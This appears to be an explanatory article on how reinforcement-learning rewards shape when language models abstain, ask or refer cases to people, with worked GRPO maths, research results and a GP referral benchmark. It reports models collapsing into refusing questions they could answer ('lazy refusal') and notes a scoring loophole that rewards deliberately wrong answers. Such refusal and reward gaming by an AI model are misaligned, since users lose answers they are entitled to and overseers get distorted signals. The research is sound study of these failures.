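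| Money cost per test | Yes | Yes, or recorded test results | Yes, if V reflects them | Pass the tests to someone whose bill doesn't count |
| Discount (Calibrate-Then-Act) | Yes | Not for document searches | No | Keep searching when the answer will probably be wrong |
| Facts revealed (IGFT) | Needs the patient's full history | Yes | Only through fixed weights for types of fact | Ask questions that will reveal nothing |
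| Experimental design (ASIG, AR-BED) | Not for the information bonus, which needs a list of possibilities | Yes | No | Separate possibilities that lead to the same advice |
| Likelier right answer (CIGAsk) | Yes, and labels for ambiguity | Yes | No | Answer one's own question* |
| Progress in diagnosis (MedAction) | Yes | Needs simulated test results | No | Reorder a test under another name*; never change the diagnosis |
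| Paired examples (CaRT) | Yes | Yes | No, the cut-offs are fixed | Keep asking when no question can help |
| Simulated future turns | Not if a judge compares the outcomes | Yes | Only if the judge considers them | Ask questions that only a cooperative user would answer |
| Naming what is missing (*Abstain-R1*) | Yes, and labels for unanswerable questions | No | No | Name information that the user can't supply |

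## Why training can turn a correct price into constant refusal

With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Jha and colleagues' Granite model came to refuse every question, although its chance of being right on some of them was apparently above the 65 percent threshold. The threshold formula identifies the policy that earns the most points on average, and refusing everything was probably not that policy. Training samples the model's current responses, makes the better-scoring ones slightly more likely, and repeats this many times, without calculating the best policy. This process can reach constant refusal and then almost stop changing.

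### One step of GRPO

Most of the training experiments on abstention use GRPO. For each question, the training program samples a group of responses, often eight, and scores them. It then gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. GRPO limits how far one step can change a response's probability. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. This penalty is the KL divergence between the two models multiplied by a small number, β.

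Suppose that two of eight responses are right, three are wrong and three say "I don't know".

| Response | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 4.5 | Advantage, λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | 1 | 1.44 | 1 | 1.01 |
| Wrong (3) | −1 | −1.12 | −4.5 | −1.27 |
| Abstained (3) | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.60 |

The abstentions get zero reward, but their advantage is positive because the group's average reward is negative. Raising λ from 1 to 4.5 makes the push towards abstaining almost four times as strong and weakens the push towards right answers.

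Many groups contain no right answer. If six responses are wrong and two abstain, each abstention has an advantage of 1.73 whatever the value of λ, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. *KARL* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) found that before training, groups of this kind were the most common among those that affect abstention. If all eight responses abstain, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

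### How the choice to answer gets stuck

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, analyse the decision to answer as a gate. For each question the model has a number v, and it answers with probability

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

When v is 2, the model answers 88 percent of the time. When v is 0 it answers half the time, and when v is −4.6 it answers 1 percent of the time. If q is the chance that its answer would be right, answering is worth m = q − (1 − q)λ on average, while abstaining is worth zero. Each training step then changes v in proportion to

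σ(v)[1 − σ(v)] × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the original model's value. In the second bracket, m is the push from the reward and β(v − v₀) is the pull back towards the original model. The factor in front multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1 percent of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in 10,000.

When a model rarely answers, the reward's push weakens because there are few answers to score. The KL penalty, which developers rely on to keep a model close to its starting point, offers little protection here. Its pull also weakens, because the penalty is averaged over the model's current responses, which by then are nearly all refusals. Even the full penalty for refusing everything is small. For an original model that answered 88 percent of the time, it is 2.1β, or about 0.1 points per question at the top of the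 range that Che and colleagues consider typical for β.

A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would grow without limit as the chance of answering approached zero, so it would keep the model answering some of the time, but standard training doesn't use it. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) removes even the weak protection of the standard penalty. It adds a special token for abstaining, which the original model never produces, and leaves that token out of the KL calculation because the penalty would otherwise be undefined.

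This would matter little if every question had its own gate, because each gate would close if the model usually got its question wrong and open if it usually got it right. Che and colleagues prove that separate gates end up close to the ideal policy. They find that collapse requires three conditions at once. First, answering every question must lose points on average. Second, the decisions to answer different questions must depend on a shared, limited signal inside the model, so that a change made for one question affects the others. Third, the model must be able to abstain during training.

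### Why the reward rises as the answers disappear

Suppose a system has a 25 percent chance of answering each of 80 hard questions correctly and a 95 percent chance on each of 20 easy ones. With λ = 4.5, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 82 percent.

| Policy | Average points per question | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 | 100% |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0% |
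| Answer only the easy questions | 0.15 | 20% |

Answering loses 3.125 points on each hard question and gains 0.725 on each easy one. Over all 100 questions, the initial push to close a shared gate is 17 times as strong as the push to open it. As the gate closes, the average reward rises from −2.36 to zero, which is 94 percent of the greatest possible improvement, while coverage falls from 100 percent to zero.

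A developer who watches only the reward will see steady progress. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, so doubling the training time about halves the loss. This looks much like an ordinary learning curve with diminishing returns. The model can recover, because answering the easy questions still earns more reward than refusing, but recovery takes far longer than the collapse.

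Jha and colleagues didn't test this account, but their results fit it. Before training, Granite was right on 48 percent of the questions it answered, and it gave up most or all of its answers only when the threshold was 50 percent or higher. Their Qwen model was right on 71 percent of its answers, above all four thresholds, and never collapsed into refusal.

On hard factual questions, a model that answers everything may often lose points overall. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 leaderboard that gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At launch, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. Che and colleagues argue that training any of the others on this rule would at first push it towards refusal, provided that it abstains whenever its confidence falls below a sharp threshold.

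### How normalization erases the penalty

Che and colleagues' other main result is about GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Once a model rarely answers, a group of eight responses seldom contains more than one answer. Suppose λ = 4.5 and a group has seven responses that abstain and one that answers.

| The single answer | Its reward | Group average | Standard deviation | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
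| Right | 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | 2.65 |
| Wrong | −4.5 | −0.563 | 1.488 | −2.65 |

A wrong answer loses four and a half times what a right answer gains, but both change the model by the same amount in training. When one response in a group of G answers and the rest defer, its advantage is √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. Every λ therefore has the same effect as λ = 1, and the threshold for answering falls from 0.82 to 0.50.

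If the model has a 70 percent chance of answering a question correctly, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the designer's rule. But when answers are rare, an answer's average advantage is 0.4 × 2.65, or 1.06, so training makes answering more likely. Once several responses in each group answer, the size of the penalty matters again and training makes answering less likely. When the chance of a correct answer is between 50 and 82 percent, the answer rate tends to settle at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size.

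Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation restores the penalty. The right answer in the table would then have an advantage of 0.875 and the wrong one −3.94, which is 4.5 times as large in magnitude. Some methods related to GRPO do this, but they can still collapse. Another popular modification discards groups in which every reward is the same and samples new ones, but this doesn't help either because the expected push per sampled response stays the same.

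Che and colleagues checked the effect by exact calculation for penalties between 1 and 9, and by training a gate with four adjustable numbers on top of a fixed language model. They did not demonstrate it by training a full language model with GRPO.

### Models that refused questions they could answer

In their full-scale experiments, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions, with λ = 4.5. The models got 15 to 35 percent of attempts right on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90 percent right on the rest. Each response had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, which let the researchers read the exact probability of answering from the model. The training method subtracted a group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that normalization could not have caused a collapse.

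Che and colleagues tracked 500 easy questions that they had kept out of training. In all three runs of the smaller model, the median chance of answering these questions fell from 100 percent to below 1 percent within ten training steps, and was below 0.002 percent by step 8,000. The model still got 94 to 97 percent right when they forced it to answer, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

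A parallel set of runs had no reward signal from the hard questions but was otherwise identical. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 100 percent, which is strong evidence that training on the hard questions made the model stop answering the easy ones. By the end of the runs that collapsed into constant refusal, both the reward's push and the pull back to the original model had practically vanished.

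The 7-billion-parameter model was more cautious from the start. When offered the option of refusing, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its chance of answering stayed near 0.01 percent for about 6,000 steps. It recovered somewhere between steps 6,310 and 7,943, and by the end its chance of answering an easy question averaged 65 percent. This was a single run, but stopping it at step 5,000 would have left a model that refused nearly everything.

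The proof does not strictly cover ordinary transformers. To extend it from a simple gate to whole written responses, Che and colleagues assume that separate parameters control the content of answers and refusals, whereas a transformer uses the same parameters for both. Their experiments show that collapse can still happen in transformers, but they tested only one family of models, on a mixture of questions built so that answering everything would lose points. They have not tested refusals that a model words freely and can make at any point in its response, as chatbots normally do.

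### Why TruthRL did not collapse

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) got good results by training models with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model was given retrieved documents. Wei and colleagues also tried two other rewards for abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold from the formula | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
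|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model trained with a reward of 0 for abstaining abstained on 84.5 percent of the questions that almost no method could answer, and answered the other 15.5 percent wrong. It still answered about three-quarters of the questions in the whole test. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same rule this model was trained on. If the score also gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

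Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory, because normalization can't distort the penalty when λ is already 1, and retrieved documents may make the questions easy enough that answering everything doesn't lose points. The figures support this for the reward of 0, where the threshold is 50 percent and the model, before training, was right on 53 percent of the questions it answered. But 53 percent is well below the 75 percent threshold in the bottom row, where the model still answered two-thirds of the questions. Perhaps the training questions were easier than the test, or the documents showed the model clearly enough which questions it could answer.

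A penalty of λ = 1 can still teach a model to abstain on everything. Gao and colleagues used the same rewards of 1, 0 and −1 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, without retrieved documents. Llama-3.1-8B started with 38.7 percent right and 55.3 percent wrong, so answering every question lost points on average. With batches of 64 questions, it soon abstained every time. Larger batches prevented total abstention, but Qwen2.5-7B still ended up abstaining on 83 percent of the questions.

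### Rewards that follow the difficulty of the question

Several methods try to prevent collapse by adjusting the reward for abstaining according to how difficult each question is for the model. This adjustment could change the threshold for answering, or only how strongly training pushes the model towards the same threshold.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes only how strongly training pushes a model toward or away from abstaining. It starts from TruthRL's reward, which already favours abstaining when fewer than half of the attempted answers in a group are right. It then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. This term is positive when p̂ is below 50 percent and negative when it is above, so TIAR pushes harder on very easy and very hard questions but leaves the threshold at 50 percent. It makes no adjustment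 when every response in the group abstains, so it can't get a model to resume answering once it has collapsed into constant refusal.

The benefit looks small. TIAR did better than TruthRL's reward at choosing when to abstain on 17 of 31 datasets, about as many as expected by chance, and average accuracy was almost the same (72.6 against 72.7 percent). Each result comes from a single training run.

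Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, does move the threshold. If at least one of the eight responses in a group is right, right answers earn 1, and wrong answers and abstentions lose 1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1. When the other seven responses all attempt an answer, the eighth earns more on average by answering if its chance of being right is above about 20 percent. That break-even point would be 32 percent for groups of four and 13 percent for groups of sixteen. The threshold therefore depends on the group size, which a developer presumably chooses to suit the available computing power, and not on how much harm a wrong answer does.

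KARL's reward can still trap a model in constant abstention, because abstaining earns 1 almost every time when nearly all the other responses abstain. Gao and colleagues therefore give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else on half of the questions in the first stage of training. When they did this for all of the questions in that stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

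| Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama, fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen before training | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen, fixed reward (1, 0, −1) | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL gave more right answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. It scores better only if λ is below 1.5 for Llama and below about 0.75 for Qwen. KARL therefore suits a trivia assistant but is a poor choice where errors do serious harm.

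In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) developed AWA-RL, a method for agents that search Wikipedia before answering. They first measure p, the agent's success rate on each question. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. The method lowers the reward for refusing if the agent refuses more often than expected, and raises it if the agent refuses less often.

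The courage factor, γ, does change the threshold for answering. Leaving aside the adjustment during training, answering is better when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. The break-even point is 50 percent at γ = 1, 38 percent at γ = 0.5 and 25 percent at γ = 0.2. But no permitted setting raises it above 50 percent, whereas an error penalty of 9 sets it at 90 percent. A developer could allow values of γ above 1, but each change would require retraining the agent.

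At γ = 0.2, AWA-RL cut the share of wrong answers from 43.6 to 27.9 percent, while right answers fell only from 55.2 to 52.9 percent. A fixed refusal reward of 0.2 produced a similar share of wrong answers (27.3 percent) but fewer right ones (48.8 percent). Both agents had first learned from examples of successful searches.

### Reporting confidence instead of refusing

Che and colleagues' own repair is to take abstention out of training. The model has to answer every question and report its confidence, and a separate program withholds the answer if the confidence is too low. To make honest reports pay, they use a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score to a speaker who reports what they believe. Their choice is the Brier score. If c is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the report earns

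1 − (Y − c)²

For an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 and reporting 1 earns 0.70.

This score needs to be combined with a reward for right answers. Without one, a model that has a 30 percent chance of being right and reports that confidence also earns 0.79 on average, but it could earn a full point by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues show that a bonus of more than 1 point for a right answer removes this incentive. They use 2 points, so the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1. Damani and colleagues, in earlier work that they cite, also combined a reward for correctness with the Brier score.

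The report can't get stuck the way the gate does, because the model gives a report every time. If q is the true chance of being right and c is the report, training pushes the report in proportion to q − c, and no shrinking factor multiplies that push. If a model reports zero for an answer with a 70 percent chance of being right, training pushes the report strongly upwards. But the score has to vary with the report across the whole range. When Che and colleagues made the score constant below the threshold, a region with no push reappeared and performance got worse.

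In simulations at λ = 4.5, where the best policy would answer 47 percent of questions, a trained gate answered none, while a trained report led the system to answer 44 percent. With the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 47 percent to about 80 percent over training, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. Coverage started low even though the model got over 90 percent of those questions right, because its confidence was hard to read accurately. The larger model finished with 98 percent coverage and 94 percent accuracy.

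Che and colleagues used a small added component to read these confidence figures from the model's internal state. They have not tested the method on confidence that a model states in words, and they cite research suggesting that stated confidence reflects a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness.

| Method | Answering pays above | What sets that level |
|---|---|---|
| TIAR | 50% | The fixed reward it starts from |
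| KARL | About 20% | The number of responses in a group |
| AWA-RL | 50% or less | The courage factor, before training |
| Confidence report | Any level | The developer or user, after training |

If a model reports its confidence separately, a developer can adjust for different stakes without retraining it. The developer could require 50 percent confidence for a question about a film and 90 percent for a drug dose, then raise the second figure after an accident. Mohamadi and colleagues put λ in the prompt to get this flexibility, but their model barely responded to it. A program that compares the reported confidence with the required figure will always apply the change, although, like Moon's external threshold, it needs confidence figures calibrated on similar cases.

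A single confidence figure is also not enough when some mistakes do more harm than others. For the man with the tight chest, the model would have to report the probability of an emergency, so that the program could send him to hospital even if that probability was only 2 or 3 percent. The developer can use the Brier score to train the model to report this probability too, if they know which patients had an emergency.

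### Whether asking can collapse in the same way

Che, Gao, Wei and their colleagues ran experiments on abstention, not on asking the user questions. Pan and colleagues list clarifying questions among the things their method doesn't handle.

The nearest evidence on inquiry comes from Zhang and colleagues' search agent. When they trained it without first showing it examples of successful searches, a fixed reward of 0.05 for refusing led it to refuse 99.9 percent of questions and answer none correctly. Refusing should have earned more on average than answering only when the chance of success was below 5 percent, and the same agent trained with no reward for refusing got 49 percent right. The KL penalty can't explain the refusals, because Zhang and colleagues had removed it. They argue that agents learn "lazy refusal" because a refusal is easier to produce than a multi-step search. Early in training,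 the agent may also have searched too badly to earn even 0.05 points on average by answering. When they first trained it on 5,000 examples of good searches, it still answered more than half of the questions when refusing earned 0.8.

In principle, a model that chooses between asking and answering could stop asking in the same way, because a penalty on questions can discourage them before the model has learned to use the replies. Constant asking, the opposite failure, should be easier to correct. Eight conversations that begin with a question can end in a mix of right and wrong answers, which gives training different rewards to compare, whereas eight refusals all earn the same reward.

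Some trained models already behave as if such a gate had closed or stuck open. Li and colleagues' model, trained on answers alone, asked for clarification on fewer than one in ten ambiguous questions, and Ding and colleagues' coding model always ran a test first. Both behaviors could have other causes. To check, a developer could adapt Che and colleagues' method by setting aside cases in which a question is known to improve the answer and tracking the model's probability of asking it throughout training.

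## Handing a case to a person: prices and limits

Most of the training experiments on abstention gave every refusal the same reward. That may be good enough for trivia, where nothing happens after "I don't know". But when a system refers a patient, someone else then decides the case. A fixed reward doesn't reflect the value of that referral, which is the expected result of the person's decision, minus the delay and effort of getting it and the time the person could have given to other patients.

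### What a referral is worth

Suppose that somebody has to decide the case, and that a right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ, whoever makes it. Let p be the system's chance of being right, s the person's chance, and k the cost of handing the case over. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)λ on average, and deferring is worth s − (1 − s)λ − k. Deferring is better when

s − p > k/(1 + λ)

The rule for handing over a case depends on how much likelier the person is to be right than the system, not on the system's confidence alone. With k = 0.5 and λ = 4, the difference must be more than 10 percentage points. A larger λ lowers that threshold, as it does with a charge for questions.

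The table uses λ = 4 and invented figures for four patients.

| Who would decide | Chance they are right (s) | Cost of handing over (k) | Worth of deferring | System should answer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor nearby | 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |
| The same doctor, four hours away | 90% | 2 | −1.5 | 50% |
| A nearby doctor who often misjudges this condition | 70% | 0.5 | −1.0 | 60% |
| A nearby specialist | 98% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 88% |

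A system that always scores zero for saying "see a professional" will apply the 80 percent threshold to all four patients. At 75 percent confidence, it will refer the patient who lives four hours away, which is worth −1.5, when answering would have been worth −0.25. For the patient with a specialist nearby, it will answer at 85 percent confidence when it should have referred. The advice is a deferral only if the patient follows it, and for someone who stays at home because they can't afford the visit, it is in effect an abstention.

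### Learning when the person is better

Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning to defer. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) considered a model that can make a prediction or pass the case to a person. They scored the model and the person together, adding the model's losses on the cases it keeps to the person's losses on the cases it passes on. Older methods applied a fixed penalty for each case passed on. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true.

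Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognizing the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that kind, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty instead of passing the case to the doctor. Likewise, if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should pass on fewer of that group's cases.

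*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors count equally and deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. It also allows an extra penalty for each case. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss from deferring as α for each error the person makes, plus a fixed β for consulting them. Setting α to 1 + λ and β to k gives the rule above.

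Suppose that a system and a doctor can each assess 100 skin lesions, again with invented figures.

| Lesion | Number | System right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 60 | 95% | 90% |
| Lesion that a doctor can judge better by touch | 25 | 60% | 90% |
| Possible melanoma without pigment | 15 | 50% | 40% |

With λ = 4 and k = 0.5, four policies give these results.

| Policy | Referrals | Right decisions | Points per 100 patients |
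|---|---|---|---|
| System decides everything | 0 | 79.5 | −2.5 |
| Doctor decides everything | 100 | 82.5 | −37.5 |
| Refer when the system is less than 80% sure | 40 | 85.5 | 7.5 |
| Refer only when the doctor is better by more than 10 points | 25 | 87 | 22.5 |

The confidence threshold sends the doctor 15 patients whom the system diagnoses better. Leaving them with the system gives more correct decisions and fewer referrals. But neither diagnoses these patients well, so a biopsy or a specialist might help far more than either opinion.

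A developer could train the model first and add a deferral rule afterwards, but Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste the model's limited capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can only separate categories with a straight line. A model trained on all the cases fits neither group well, while one trained together with the deferral rule defers to the expert on the larger group and learns the smaller one. Their method needs only a sample of the expert's past decisions and the correct answers for those cases.

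### How people decide the cases they receive

Past decisions are a good guide only if people decide a referred case as they would have decided it anyway. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, found that they don't. Participants looked for animals in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras that an AI model was unsure how to classify. The researchers varied whether participants saw the model's prediction and whether they were told that the model had deferred. People were most accurate when they knew about the deferral but could not see the prediction.

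That arrangement worked less well in medicine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 US clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and each disease had its own treatment. An AI model scored each disease. For one group, the researchers replaced the model's wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the diseases on which the model was wrong, plus a few correct scores that the researchers withheld to imitate an imperfect deferral system.

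| | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring removed the extra unnecessary treatment that the wrong predictions had caused, but the clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. The difference in overall accuracy (62 versus 55 percent) could be chance, but the rise in missed treatment from 31 to 42 percent was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. They could also see the model's scores for the other diseases, which may have distracted them.

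Every clinician worked through the cases without AI first, so tiredness may have contributed, though it's not clear why it would increase only one kind of error. Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by two points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

The reward should therefore set s to the person's accuracy after a handover, which may be lower than their accuracy when working alone. It also needs more than one accuracy figure, because the handover changed the mix of errors, and Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients.

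Cases that are hard for an AI system may also be hard for people. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studied sepsis cases in which an AI model's advice was weak. Clinicians working without the model chose an optimal treatment, as judged by five experts, in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1 percent). When a system hands over such a case because its confidence is low, the person who receives it may be just as unsure.

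A good handover could make the person more likely to be right. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a chatbot called AMIE interviewed simulated patients and left all individual advice to a supervising doctor. The supervisors strongly preferred AMIE's consultations to those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors who worked under the same restriction. The supervising doctor doesn't have to conduct the interview under this arrangement, but still has to decide every case.

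### What happens when referrals pile up

There is little direct evidence on heavy referral loads. Jabbour and colleagues gave each clinician nine cases, and the sepsis study gave four to six, so neither study can show how well a doctor judges the fortieth referral of the day.

The load matters even if doctors never tire, because waits grow faster than the number of cases. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, cases arrive at random, and one doctor takes a varying time over each. The average wait is the average time per case multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the doctor's time that cases take up. If a case takes 15 minutes on average, a 19 percent increase in cases that raises this share from 80 to 95 percent lengthens the average wait from one hour to four and three-quarter hours.

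The cost of a referral, k, therefore depends on how many other patients the system is referring. A reward that scores each conversation separately can't account for this, because the cost of each referral looks small on its own. Bondi and colleagues dealt with this by capping the share of images their system could defer at 1 percent, to reflect how much human work is available to a project.

### Two opposite mistakes in general practice

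Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, tested how well language models choose between treating a patient and referring them. They built 2,428 cases from real visits to general practitioners (GPs), and two senior physicians checked the cases. The model plays the GP and can ask a question, examine the patient, order a test, diagnose, treat or refer. Another language model plays the patient, who may be impatient, forgetful or confused. Each consultation can last up to ten turns.

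At the end, a model can miss a referral by treating a patient who needed a specialist or a hospital, or it can needlessly refer a patient whom a GP could have managed. The test set had 201 patients who needed referral and 284 who did not.

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Referrals missed | Needless referrals | Right choice between treating and referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.0% | 67.2% | 27.8% | 55.9% |
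| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 47.8% | 41.5% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 51.2% | 38.4% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.7% | 77.1% | 13.4% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.7% | 40.3% | 71.8% | 41.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at diagnosis but missed two-thirds of the required referrals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed more than three-quarters. Kimi K2.6 missed fewer but referred cases unnecessarily. Some of its 71.8 percent may be consultations that ran out of turns, since it used 8.7 turns on average. Models released since then may do better.

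None of these models was good at telling patients who needed referral from those who didn't. Opus referred 33 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second. Treating every patient would have been right 58.6 percent of the time, and of the 21 models Chen and colleagues tested, only Sonnet did better. Changing the penalty for referral would mostly trade missed referrals for unnecessary ones, or the reverse, just as charging doctors for tests cuts useful and useless tests alike.

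The benchmark's rules may explain some of the missed referrals. Once a model states a diagnosis, it can only treat, whereas real GPs often name the disease they suspect and then refer the patient. The instructions warned the models about this rule, but a model that followed ordinary practice would still have lost the chance to refer. The correct answers also reflect one primary-care network's referral habits.

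Chen and colleagues count missed referrals and needless referrals equally when they score models. If a missed referral counted twice as much as a needless one, a system that referred all 485 patients without asking a question would beat every model in the table. It would make 284 needless referrals and miss none, while GPT-5.4, for example, made 109 needless referrals and missed 103 necessary ones, for a weighted total of 315. No clinic could refer every patient, so a reward that penalizes missed referrals more heavily must also protect specialists' time.

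### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer who can't work out a price can set a limit instead. In a constrained decision process, the designer caps the average of some quantity, such as the share of required referrals that the system misses or the money it spends on tests. Training then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the cap.

The usual method turns the cap back into a price. The training program maximizes

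average reward − μ × (average cost − limit)

where μ (the Greek letter mu) is called a multiplier. After each round of training, the program raises μ if the cost is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under the limit. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) notes that, under certain mathematical conditions, the constrained problem and the priced one have the same best value. A limit then has a matching price, and the designer doesn't have to guess it.

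In the skin clinic, referring one of the 25 patients whom the doctor can judge better by touch raises the chance of a right decision by 30 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 points when λ = 4. The handover penalty is 0.5 points, so the system refers all 25. If the clinic has room for only ten, too many referrals push μ up until it reaches 1.0. The total penalty for a referral is then 1.5 points, so the system gains nothing by making one and can refer ten of the 25 and treat the rest. The one point added by μ is the value of the appointment used, which is the part of the penalty that a designer would find hardest to estimate.

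### Whether accuracy can buy off safety

Chen and colleagues argue for limits because a model can otherwise make up for unsafe behaviour with accurate diagnoses. Their training gave 5 points for a correct diagnosis and up to 3 for the treatment, and capped the multiplier for the wrong choice between treating and referring at 6. If a reward simply added these up for a patient with cancer, a model that treated the patient instead of referring them, but got the diagnosis and treatment right, would score 2 points (5 + 3 − 6), while a model that referred the patient at once would score 0.

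But a penalty of 9 would remove that incentive, so the example shows only that 6 is too low. A limit also involves a trade-off, because somebody has to decide whether the system may miss 1 percent of referrals or 5 percent, and each choice accepts some harm to save something else. The system may then miss as many referrals as the limit allows. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to cross a grid with patches of lava, which it was allowed to enter in at most 1 percent of attempts. As training went on, the multiplier adjusted and the rate of entering lava rose towards the limit.

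The better argument for a limit is that it is easier to choose than a price. A hospital manager can say that the clinic has room for 40 referrals a day, or that missing more than one heart attack in 100 is unacceptable, and anyone can check whether the system complied. Few people could say whether a missed referral should lose 6 points or 9. A limit is less suitable when conditions change. In a bad flu season, a fixed cap on referrals forces the system to turn away sicker patients than usual, whereas a fixed price lets referrals rise with need.

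### Results of training against a limit

Girgis and colleagues adapt GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation. Che and colleagues showed that this division can erase an error penalty. It causes a similar problem here if the program combines the reward and the costs into one score before dividing, because changing one multiplier then also changes the weight of everything else. Girgis and colleagues instead standardize the reward and each cost separately, then combine them using the multipliers.

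They tried this on a driving test, where the limits required the car to obey each of three safety rules in 99 percent of scenes. The share of scenes in which it stayed on the drivable part of the road rose from 78.9 to 92.8 percent, still short of the limit, and the car made less progress along its route. On school mathematics problems, they rewarded short answers and set a limit on wrong ones. The largest model got 88.7 percent right, compared with 76.8 percent under a rival method that weighted the goals instead. The rival method gave up some correctness for brevity, producing answers half as long.

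Chen and colleagues used the constrained method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their GP cases.

| | Correct diagnoses | Referrals missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

In one case, a patient had blood in the stool and an examination found a mass in the rectum. The untrained model diagnosed cancer and tried to treat it in general practice, while the trained one referred the patient urgently. But the trained model still missed 82.1 percent of the required referrals. Out of 201 patients, it missed three fewer than a model trained with ordinary GRPO, a difference that could easily be chance.

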